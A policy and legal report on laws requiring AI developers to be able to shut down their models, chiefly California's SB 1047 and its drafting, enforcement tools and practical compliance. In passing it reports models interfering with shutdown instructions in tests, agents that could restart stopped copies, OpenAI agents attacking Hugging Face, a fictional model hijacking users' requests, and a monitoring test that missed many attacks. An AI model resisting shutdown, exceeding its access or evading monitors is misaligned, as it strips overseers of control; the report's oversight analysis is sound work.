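# Laws requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their models

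## What it means to shut down an AI model, and what a law can require

Laws on the shutdown of artificial intelligence (AI) would require the developer of a large AI model to be able to switch it off. A prominent early example was Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In 2026 the idea returned in bills in Congress and in recommendations from the same governor's office. A law can require developers to have this ability without giving any official the power to order its use. Readers of each text therefore need to check separately whether the developer must be able to stop its model and whether the state can make the developer do so.

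### One model in many places

To train a model, a developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of processors for weeks or months, while a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Stopping a training run is easy. The developer cancels a job on machines it owns or rents, and keeps whatever weights the run had saved by then.

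Running a finished model is called inference. A popular service runs many identical copies at once across several data centres. The public reaches them through a website or an app, and other companies through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the servers. The developer can block one account, refuse all outside requests, or stop the servers. If it only refuses outside requests, the model may still be running for the developer's own staff.

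Many customers rent a model through a cloud company's service, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, rather than from its developer. The weights then run on the cloud company's machines, so a developer that wants to stop every copy may need that company's help. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern models in use, lists several vendors with documented procedures for throttling, suspending or ending access. For Bedrock, however, it cites Amazon's standard procedure for retiring a service, which includes notice to customers and help in moving elsewhere. That procedure suits a planned retirement better than an emergency.

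Customers also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on their own material, such as a law firm's contracts. This produces a new set of weights. The new model is called a derivative, a term that also covers unchanged copies and copies combined with other software. *Beyond Training* rates an off-switch as usable today against a misbehaving user, or when the company running the model cooperates, but much weaker against a hostile party who fine-tunes the model.

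Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download such a model and run it on machines the developer doesn't control. The developer cannot shut down those copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised processors, which typically sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most people can pay. A government could intervene there, but it would be acting against whoever owns the computers, and a duty on the developer would not help it. This bottleneck may not last. The same paper discusses peer-to-peer networks that could train or run a model with no obvious point at which to intervene.

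How hard a shutdown looks depends mostly on which of these copies one means. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it relatively straightforward technically, provided the systems have not spread beyond data centres. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) stresses that strong systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is on phones, on laptops and across networks, and that one would have to find all of it first. That is a fair worry about AI in general, but it applies less to a single developer's largest models, which need a data centre to run, unless the weights have got out.

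An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, so that it can send email, run code or move money. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous activity, distinguishes the model, which only issues a request, from the ordinary program that carries it out. Revoking an agent's password, closing its account or cutting its connection can therefore halt it without touching the model. Stopping the model, however, may leave in place tasks that the agent has already scheduled and instructions that it has already sent. Businesses that use agents are often badly prepared to halt them. According to a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of organisations have no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

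### Four things inside the phrase "kill switch"

Journalists and politicians use "kill switch" for different arrangements. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, applied it to voluntary promises that AI companies made around a summit in Seoul. Perez reads those promises as covering the delay or withholding of a model, not the shutdown of one already running. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported that the California governor's office used the phrase in November 2026 for a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines a duty on developers with an emergency power for the federal government. Anadolu Agency explained that under the bill the company, rather than government officials, would build the shutdown mechanism and use it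 when ordered to.

Shutting down an AI model can involve four separate things. The first is the technical ability to stop the model. The second is a legal duty to keep that ability, whether or not anyone ever uses it, which this report calls a shutdown capability duty. The third is the decision to use the ability in a particular case. The fourth is the legal authority of an official or a court to require its use, which this report calls a shutdown order power.

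The law on oil refineries separates the ability to shut down, the authority to decide on a shutdown, and the government's power to order one. A safe shutdown relies on sensors, control logic and valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state in a set order. Simply cutting the power is dangerous because the plant holds hot, pressurized material, and an abrupt halt can cause the release the operator wanted to prevent. American safety rules require the owner to maintain the shutdown equipment and to have emergency shutdown procedures, which amounts to a duty to be able to shut down. People on the site make the decision. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California specified that any employee may recommend a shutdown over a process safety hazard, and that the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Separate statutes give the government the power to order a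 halt.

Good equipment does not guarantee that people will decide to shut a system down. Perez recounts that when alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the staff attributed them to a familiar fault, and a gas release killed four workers.

AI laws can likewise contain some of these elements without the others. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It also requires businesses that use such a system to suspend it when they have reason to consider it a risk, so the decision is not entirely theirs. Public authorities may not press the button themselves, but they can have a system withdrawn from the market or recalled. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found that only seven had any binding requirement about stopping.

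Perez also reviewed about 1,400 incidents in a public database of AI harms and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In roughly 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring usually had a practical means of stopping the system, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles and robots, the means were mostly absent. These findings deserve some caution because two language models did the first coding, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases before Perez resolved their disagreements. The database also includes only publicly reported incidents. If the pattern is even roughly right, a law that required only the ability to stop a system would leave many informational harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, unaddressed.

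### Penalties, injunctions and administrative orders

If a developer can shut down its model but refuses, the legal tools the statute provides determine what the government can do and how soon.

A civil penalty is money that a violator pays to the government. Depending on the statute, either a court imposes it in a suit brought by an attorney general or an agency imposes it after a hearing. The penalty comes after the violation, often long after, and does not itself stop the conduct, but the prospect of paying it can deter a developer from breaking the law. A penalty can also help enforce an order. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that fails to comply when the European Commission requires it to withdraw a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

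An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a party that disobeys can be punished for contempt. A judge can issue one only if someone with the right to sue asks for it. Because a full trial may take years, courts can grant a preliminary injunction in the meantime, but the federal test requires more than a possibility of irreparable harm. In an urgent case, a judge may grant a temporary restraining order within hours, occasionally without hearing the other side, and it lasts for days or weeks. The US government obtained one in 2011 against the operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. Even then, as Perez points out, investigators must first notice the threat and work out where to interrupt it, and harm can continue while they do.

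An administrative order comes from an agency. Where the statute allows it, the company must obey at once and can argue afterwards. The speed varies a great deal between statutes:

| Danger | Who can order the halt | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger in a workplace | A federal court, when the Secretary of Labor petitions it; the inspector can only warn and recommend | As fast as the court acts |
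| Dangerous air pollution | The federal environmental regulator, by its own order where a lawsuit is impracticable | At once, for up to 60 days |
| Unsafe aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration, by emergency order | At once |

In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Only aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. States have comparable powers where they issue permits. California suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. If a developer doesn't need a permit to run its model, an order to shut the model down requires some other legal basis.

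An agency that acts quickly risks having a court undo its order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the moratorium, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, because the judge's injunction covered only the first order.

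Software, unlike aircraft, is easily copied, and strangers may hold copies of a model that a company has been ordered to shut down. The order binds only that company and perhaps those acting with it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The proof of deletion was a sworn statement from the company. Perez considers verification the central weakness of such orders, because weights can be copied quickly and outsiders cannot easily confirm that every copy is gone.

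### Vetoes, later amendments and preemption

American legislative procedure also affects which requirements end up binding AI developers. In California, a bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it and send the legislature the reasons. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so for more than forty years. In practice a veto is final, and the bill's supporters have to start again with a new one.

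New York's governor often signs a bill after legislative leaders have agreed to change it. The legislature then passes the changes as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment, usually early in the next session. These amendments can be substantial, so the bill as the two houses first passed it may include duties that never took effect.

Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's supremacy clause, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption where a company could not obey both sets of rules, where the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose, or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules. A federal shutdown statute could therefore add to the duties that states impose or eliminate them, even if its own duties were weaker.

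## How California's shutdown clause was written, February to August 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 with a shutdown clause on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended the bill at least nine times before both houses passed it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last amendment to 22 August. The main requirement hardly changed. In both the first and last texts, the developer of a very large model had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The amendments changed which developers had to comply and, more importantly, which copies of a model a "full shutdown" covered.

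### The February definition

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) at first defined a full shutdown broadly. It meant that a covered model (roughly, one that took an enormous amount of computing to train) and all its copies and derivatives would stop operating on "all computers and storage devices within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones. A copy remained a derivative however much a customer retrained it.

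The phrase "a person" was a problem because the drafters did not specify which person they meant. If they meant the developer, the clause covered only machines that the developer owned or rented, which it could stop. But the bill defined a person as more or less any individual, company or private organisation. If the drafters meant anyone, a developer that had published its weights would have needed a way to stop copies on strangers' computers. The narrower reading is more sensible, since no developer of an open-weight model could have complied with the other. Still, a company deciding whether to publish its weights could hardly rely on a court to choose the narrower reading.

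The definition also had smaller problems. It covered only the operation of a covered model, meaning one that a developer had already trained, so it was unclear whether a "full shutdown" included halting a training run in progress. It was also unclear what it would mean for a model to cease operating on a storage device, since a file on a disk does not operate. The drafters may have meant deletion, but they dealt with deletion elsewhere, among the orders a court could make.

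### A duty that safe models could escape

In the early drafts, the developer of a covered model needed a shutdown capability only if it could not make a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that the developer could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to determine before training whether it could make this finding.

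A hazardous capability was the ability to enable certain disasters in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them, and other threats of comparable severity.

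A developer could make the determination before training if it expected the new model to score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a positive determination. It then had to certify the finding under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination had to build the shutdown capability, along with the bill's other safeguards, before it started training. It tested the model after training, and the shutdown duty ended if the results supported a positive determination.

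The clause was a precaution for models that nobody had yet shown to be safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described it that way and called the shutdown capability a "kill switch". The standard for exemption from the duty was high, since a developer had to allow a margin for safety and count capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. For a developer of open-weight models, this meant vouching for the safety of versions that other people might make.

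The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". The test stayed much the same, but "shall" became "may", so a developer no longer had to assess a model before training it. A developer without an exemption still had to meet the shutdown requirement. The definition of full shutdown did not change.

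The April text also kept a March rule for developers that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith. To remain in compliance, such a developer had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training. It also had to stop operating the model, not just be able to stop it, until it had met the bill's other requirements.

The exemption was removed in June. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained why in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a "catch-22" because a developer had to decide whether a model was safe before training it, but had to train it to test it. The Chamber concluded that the bill would prevent developers from training frontier models altogether. That was an exaggeration, because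 by then a developer that could not tell whether its model qualified could skip the assessment and train under the full set of duties. But the Chamber was right that claiming the exemption meant judging a model that did not yet exist.

The committee's own reason for removing the exemption seems better. The bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to release some of them from its requirements entirely. Without the exemption, every developer of a covered model would have needed a shutdown capability, even if tests suggested the model was harmless.

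### The open-weight objection

The same committee analysis said the shutdown requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". It quoted an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations. The Chamber argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for later uses they could not control, which would impede them from publishing models at all. The Chamber represented industry opponents who had many other complaints about the bill, but it was right that developers have no control over downloaded copies. Even a switch in the accompanying software would not help much, because anyone who has the weights can run them with different software.

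People who build on published models also worried that if the law required a developer to be able to stop every copy, the copy in their own product might contain a switch that someone else could use. They could then lose what they had built at any time. The committee addressed this fear by assuring the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The drafters had already tried once to repair the wording, in the version of 5 June. They replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster, meaning a large group of linked machines capable of training AI. They also excluded models that users had obtained under a standard public licence that anyone could accept, where the licensor had no discretion over who received it and the parties had not negotiated it separately.

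The Chamber called this exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. The first complaint was fair, since a reader had to work through several negatives to learn what a shutdown did not include. The exclusion might also not have protected a company that published its weights but reserved the right to refuse some users. Because the drafters named cluster operators, the clause also covered copies that customers ran on a cloud company's machines, unless the licence exclusion applied.

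The committee's June redraft replaced the licence test with a list of what a shutdown had to stop: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives outside the developer's control no longer counted. The committee explained that the new wording allowed a developer to build the shutdown capability "into hardware used to train or run a model, rather than the model itself".

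The redraft had two flaws of its own. First, it defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed items, so a developer might have argued that halting one was enough. Second, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the model itself. This probably mattered little, because the bill classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a stranger's download was outside the definition unless the developer controlled it. By the time the bill passed, legislators had changed "any" to "all" and applied the control test to the model as well.

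| Text | What had to stop | Whose copies | Copies that strangers had downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 16 April | The model, all copies and all derivatives | Those on machines that "a person" held or rented | Unclear |
| 5 June | The model, all copies and all derivatives | Those on machines that the original developer or a cluster operator held or rented | Outside on the strangers' own computers; on a cluster, outside only under a standard public licence |
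| Committee redraft, 18 June | Any of: training, the model, derivatives | For derivatives, those that a developer controlled; for the model, no stated limit | Outside, if one treats each copy as a derivative |
| Final text, 28–29 August | All of: training, the model, derivatives | Those that a developer controlled | Outside |

The same redraft closed a loophole that would have let a developer avoid the bill almost entirely. Earlier versions exempted derivatives from most duties, even if the original developer owned and ran them. The committee pointed out that a company could have trained a model, copied it unchanged to different hardware, and claimed that the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

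### The text that passed

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed the amended version the next day. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists fifteen minutes of discussion on the Assembly floor and two in the Senate. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets out the shutdown requirement in a definition and a two-part duty.

The definition is in section 22602(k). A "full shutdown" is the cessation of operation of everything on this list:

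1. the training of a covered model;
2. a covered model that a developer controls;
3. all derivatives of covered models that a developer controls.

The first item settled the February draft's uncertainty about training runs. The other two required a developer to be able to stop the original model and the developer's own copies, including modified copies and copies it had built into other software. The developer did not have to delete anything, because weights stored on a disk have already ceased to operate if no computer is running them.

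Section 22603(a)(2)(A) required the developer to implement the capability to shut down a covered model "promptly", and to do so "before beginning to initially train" the model. The legislature left the method to the developer and did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours.

Section 22603(a)(2)(B) required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. Legislators added the provision later in the summer, after the June redraft. The provision did not forbid or delay a shutdown that would cause disruption. Its wording is slightly awkward, because it refers to the risk of shutting down "particular" derivatives, while a full shutdown by definition includes every derivative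 the developer controls. A developer that left one copy running to protect an electricity grid, for example, would not have carried out a full shutdown. The provision could still have influenced whether the developer began a full shutdown, in what order it stopped the copies, and how much warning it gave.

A developer also had to describe in its safety protocol when it would use the shutdown capability. In February, the protocol had to specify the conditions that "would require" a full shutdown. The final text changed this to the conditions under which a developer "would enact" one, which sounds less like an obligation and more like a statement of the developer's plans.

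### The thresholds

Before 2027, a newly trained model counted as a covered model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) and the computing cost more than $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable assessment, based on average cloud prices when training began. The bill defined a computing cluster partly by a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster running at exactly that rate would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that developers had used roughly a tenth as many operations to train the most advanced models then available.

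The February draft applied regardless of training cost. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and models that developers could expect to perform about as well as such a model had in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller and cheaper models would have come under the law. By 5 June the drafters had dropped the performance test and added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. This protected small companies, but a developer that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would have had no shutdown duty. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a state body, could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation.

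A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The company then became a developer with its own shutdown duty. The June redraft included the operations threshold but not the cost condition, which was added later.

The committee doubted that the fine-tuning threshold suited its purpose. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable specifications indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. Someone could therefore alter a model significantly while staying far below the threshold, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result. The committee wrote that it was unclear whether a developer could guarantee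 safety across so wide a range of changes. The problem was milder for shutdown, because the original developer only had to stop the altered versions it controlled.

The $10 million figure also seems to have caused a drafting mistake. Legislators added it to the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy that fell below the operations threshold was a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which the two conditions for a newly trained model coincide, $10 million buys 10^25 operations. Most ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so most fine-tuned copies would not have been derivatives. Presumably nobody intended this, and a court might have avoided the result by treating a lightly altered copy as the covered model itself. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide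 apparently by supporters of the bill, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version.

### How far "controlled by" answered the objection

Wiener defended the finished bill in general terms. Fortune (2024) reported that at a news conference on 26 August he called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill" that would not impede innovation, but acknowledged that his latest amendments did not give the industry everything it had asked for. In its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the campaign for the bill attributed those changes to conversations with open-source stakeholders and others. The unsigned guide gave the clearest reply on published weights, explaining that a developer who has released a model's weights does not control the copies other people use, and so has no duty to be able to shut them down.

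The natural reading of the final text is that a company would have had to be able to stop only its own training runs and its own copies of a model. On that reading, a company could have published its weights and still complied, which answers the complaint that the law demanded the impossible. It would not have needed to put a switch in the published model, so people who built on the model had no reason to fear that the developer would use one.

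The legislature did not define "controlled", however, so some arrangements would have been hard to classify. One example is a cloud company running a model on its own machines under a contract with the developer. The February definition expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final one has no equivalent phrase. A court might have found that a developer with a contractual right to have the model switched off controlled that copy, or it might have looked only at who ran the machines. A licence that lets a developer withdraw permission to use published weights raises a similar difficulty, because the developer would have a legal right to stop the copies but no practical way to do it. The guide's answer is reasonable there too, but a court would not have to follow an unsigned summary.

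The amendment did much less to address the other half of the Chamber's objection, which was about liability. The control test limited the shutdown duty, the duty to report safety incidents and the duty to protect derivatives from intruders. It did not limit the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for disasters much like those in the February list. Nor did it limit the ban on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such harm. A company considering open release would still have had to think about what strangers might do with its weights, and its inability to recall them was a reason for more caution. Developers still had grounds to object that the bill might discourage open release, though the shutdown clause was no longer the main one.

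The bill also required the operator of a computing cluster to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. There was no exception for open-weight models. Few customers rent that much computing power, so the requirement would not have affected an ordinary programmer with a downloaded model, but it could have let an operator shut down a large company's service that ran an open-weight model on a rented cluster.

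The control test also limited what the clause could do for safety. It excluded stolen copies as well as those the developer had published on purpose. The developer did not have to be able to shut down a stolen copy, and in most cases could not have done so. If a theft of weights demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, the developer had to report it to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it.

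## What the clause would have required in practice

SB 1047 left the engineering of a full shutdown to the developer, so working out what compliance would have involved means combining the bill's related duties with research on withdrawing models already in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods cybersecurity teams use for break-ins to set out how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model after release. It predates the bill and covers only models whose developers still control access.

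### A hypothetical developer

Suppose SB 1047 had become law. A hypothetical developer has three models, all large and costly enough for the clause to apply to them as covered models. It is training the first, a new model, on a rented computing cluster. It sells the second, its current model, through its own API, which runs on servers it owns, and two cloud companies sell the same model from their machines. A federal defence agency runs a copy on a classified network, and an insurance company has a version that it fine-tuned on its own claims. The developer's staff use agents built on the current model to write and run code. The third is an older model whose weights the developer published some years ago.

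| Copy or run | Must the developer be able to stop it? | What stopping it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training run on the rented cluster | Yes | Cancel the job, including any copies that generate material for training |
| Its own API | Yes | Stop the model's servers in every data centre |
| Copies on two cloud platforms | Unclear; more likely if its contracts let it have them switched off | Each cloud company stops its copies, region by region |
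| Copy on the classified network | Probably not | The agency stops it |
| The insurer's fine-tuned version | Yes, if it runs on the developer's servers; unclear if the insurer holds the weights | Stop the servers, or get the insurer to do so |
| Internal agents | Yes | Stop the model's servers, revoke the agents' passwords and cancel scheduled tasks |
| Older open-weight model | Only the copies that the developer runs itself | Stop those servers; nobody can recall the downloads |

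### Listing the copies

The developer would first have to list the copies of its model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping records of who has access to a model and how, whether anyone else holds the full model, and where it runs. Public products are easy to list, but a developer may forget the half-trained versions that researchers load for experiments, or a copy that a safety team set up for a test and never switched off. A full shutdown would include these because they are the developer's own copies.

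The duty began before training, when the only thing to stop would have been a job on a cluster. As the developer added data centres, partners and agents, the shutdown capability would have had to cover them too. The bill did not quite spell this out. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the duties as applying "prior to and during training", which goes beyond the bill's own words and still omits the years of use that follow. The final text from the California Legislature better supports a continuing duty, because it would have made developers re-evaluate their safeguards and "capabilities" every year. A developer that could cancel its training run but had never built a way to stop its API would have had trouble claiming it could carry out a full shutdown.

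It is also unclear whether a full shutdown meant stopping one covered model or all of the developer's covered models. The duty applied before a developer trained "a covered model", which suggests one model at a time. Yet the definition included "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", without limiting them to derivatives of that model. The hypothetical developer could satisfy both readings with a separate shutdown mechanism for each of its models and a way to trigger them together.

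### Which copies the developer "controls"

The developer clearly controls the copies on its own servers. That includes its internal agents, because a copy combined with other software is still a derivative.

The copies on cloud platforms are harder for a developer to shut down. According to AWS's *Data protection*, in the Amazon Bedrock documentation, Amazon keeps a separate account for each model supplier in every region where Bedrock is available. Amazon's staff own and run those accounts, and the supplier has no access to them, so a developer cannot log in and switch off its model but has to ask Amazon to do it.

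The clause would reach these copies if a court read "controlled" broadly, but not if it read the word narrowly, to mean running the machines. The narrow reading fits the ordinary sense of the word, especially if the contract lets the cloud company keep serving the model through a notice period. But the bill also used "controlled by the developer" to define which derivatives a developer had to protect from theft, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. On the narrow reading, the developer would arguably have had no duty to secure the copies on the two cloud platforms. Legislators probably did not intend that, since a thief could do as much damage with those weights as with any others. The narrow reading would also have given developers a reason not to ask their partners for the right to stop the model.

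O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require partners who hold a model's weights to comply with decisions to restrict or withdraw it. For the hypothetical developer, a useful contract would name a contact at each cloud company who can be reached at night, set a deadline for shutting the model down, and require confirmation that it has stopped running in every region.

The copy on the classified network is probably outside the clause. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a similar arrangement to a federal appeals court in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, the company could not see into them, had no technical ability to control them and had no "kill switch". Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic also said it no longer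 had access. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress its lack of control. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk, and it was trying to rebut that in the filing, as Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* explains. The government maintained that Anthropic could control how the military used its models. If Anthropic was right, a developer in its position would not control such a copy on either reading of "control".

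The bill made an exception, even for copies the developer controlled, where its requirements would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract. A contract would presumably qualify if it forbade the developer to interrupt the service, but not if it never mentioned shutdown. The exception applied only to use under the contract, so the developer would still have needed to be able to stop the same model on its public API.

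The status of the insurer's version depends on where it runs. If the insurer fine-tuned the model through the developer's service, the new weights are on the developer's servers, and the developer controls them. Read literally, the definition of a derivative might exclude a version that was cheap to make because of the $10 million drafting error, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that error.

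If the insurer holds the weights, the developer may have only a right to end the licence, which would not by itself stop the model. A developer could get more practical control by supplying software that stops working unless it regularly receives permission from the developer's server. This works only if the insurer cannot extract the weights. A developer with this kind of control would find it hard to deny that it controlled the copy.

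### Stopping the computing

A developer can instruct a model to stop, as a user would. It can also stop the model's computation entirely by ending the program that runs it or cutting power to the machines. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that models have reportedly interfered with shutdown instructions in tests. The clause called for "cessation of operation", so a developer that could only instruct the model to stop could hardly have claimed to comply. Gruetzemacher's plan for containing an out-of-control AI system targets the things it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power.

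The software that manages large online services usually restarts any copy of a program that stops, because it is set up to recover from accidental failures. Before ending the program that runs a model, engineers therefore have to set the number of copies to zero, or the model will be running again within minutes.

Training runs can also have more than one part. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a common late stage of training called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to prompts, and the developer's system scores them and updates the model. The copies of the model that write the answers may run on different machines from the program that adjusts the weights. A developer that stopped only that program would leave those copies running.

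Internal agents need the most thought, because staff may have given them permission to start servers or change settings. An agent with enough access could start a new copy of the model after someone had stopped the old one, either by design or because its software automatically retries failed tasks. The developer would therefore want to keep the stop controls in accounts that no agent can use. It could also buy a tool for halting agents, such as the "Agent Kill Switch" sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft. According to Axios, this tool can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. Such a tool could prevent an agent from doing further damage, but it would not be a full shutdown, because the model behind the agent would still be running.

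### A total stop

O'Brien, Ee and Williams list many ways to restrict a model without shutting it down. A developer can block particular users, limit the number of requests, filter dangerous answers, or stop the model from using tools. It can also take the model off the market, power off the machines, or destroy the model.

None of the partial restrictions would have been a full shutdown under SB 1047, because the definition required "all of the following" to cease operating. Even taking the model off the market would not have been enough if the developer's staff kept using it. Destroying the model would have gone further than the clause required. The clause required only that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown, so they could still have chosen a milder response to a smaller problem, which would have been sensible in most cases.

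The difference matters most for customers a developer would want to exempt from a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep a list of essential users, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. In one of their fictional cases, a company considers doing this after attackers get around its safeguards, but decides against it because the attackers could break into the essential users' accounts and continue from there. Under SB 1047, a developer with such a list would still have needed to be able to cut off the users on it.

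A total stop also makes it harder to investigate what went wrong. In another of their cases, the company's security team tests the model after an emergency shutdown and discovers that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests. Those tests require running the model, and under SB 1047's definition, running even an isolated copy in a laboratory would have ended the full shutdown. But the bill did not say how long a full shutdown had to last, so the developer could presumably have stopped everything and then started one copy under tight security.

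### Who may use it

The bill required the developer to make senior staff responsible for compliance with its safety protocol, but it did not say who would decide on a shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams explain the main choices without recommending one. A company can reserve the decision for its leaders or let any of several people make it. For the second option, they cite Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production.

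In the case of the hijacked requests, strange answers begin at one in the morning. When bad answers exceed a preset limit, the API closes to all but essential users, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. Because the company's written plan allows it, the leader of the security team orders an emergency shutdown without waking them. If the plan had required the chief executive's approval, the model would have kept running until someone reached her.

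OpenAI changed its own rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios, an automated monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is better than requiring staff to prove the danger first, because they must pause the activity even if they are still unsure. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems.

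Gruetzemacher favours automatic stops for accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, and compares them to the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall sharply. If an AI system deliberately works against its operators, he prefers a planned series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise.

Automatic stops depend on the monitor that triggers them. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tries and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures may not predict performance on real ones. If a monitor is too sensitive, however, staff stop taking its alarms seriously. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

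### How fast is "promptly"?

The bill required a capability to "promptly enact" a shutdown, but legislators did not set a time limit or say when it would start. In an emergency, a developer has to notice the problem, decide to act, stop the copies and check that they have stopped. "Promptly enact" most naturally applies to the time after the decision, so a developer that took a week to decide and then stopped every copy in ten minutes would arguably have had the required capability. The protocol would have been a better check on slow decisions, because the developer had to describe its conditions for a shutdown in detail and then follow the protocol as written.

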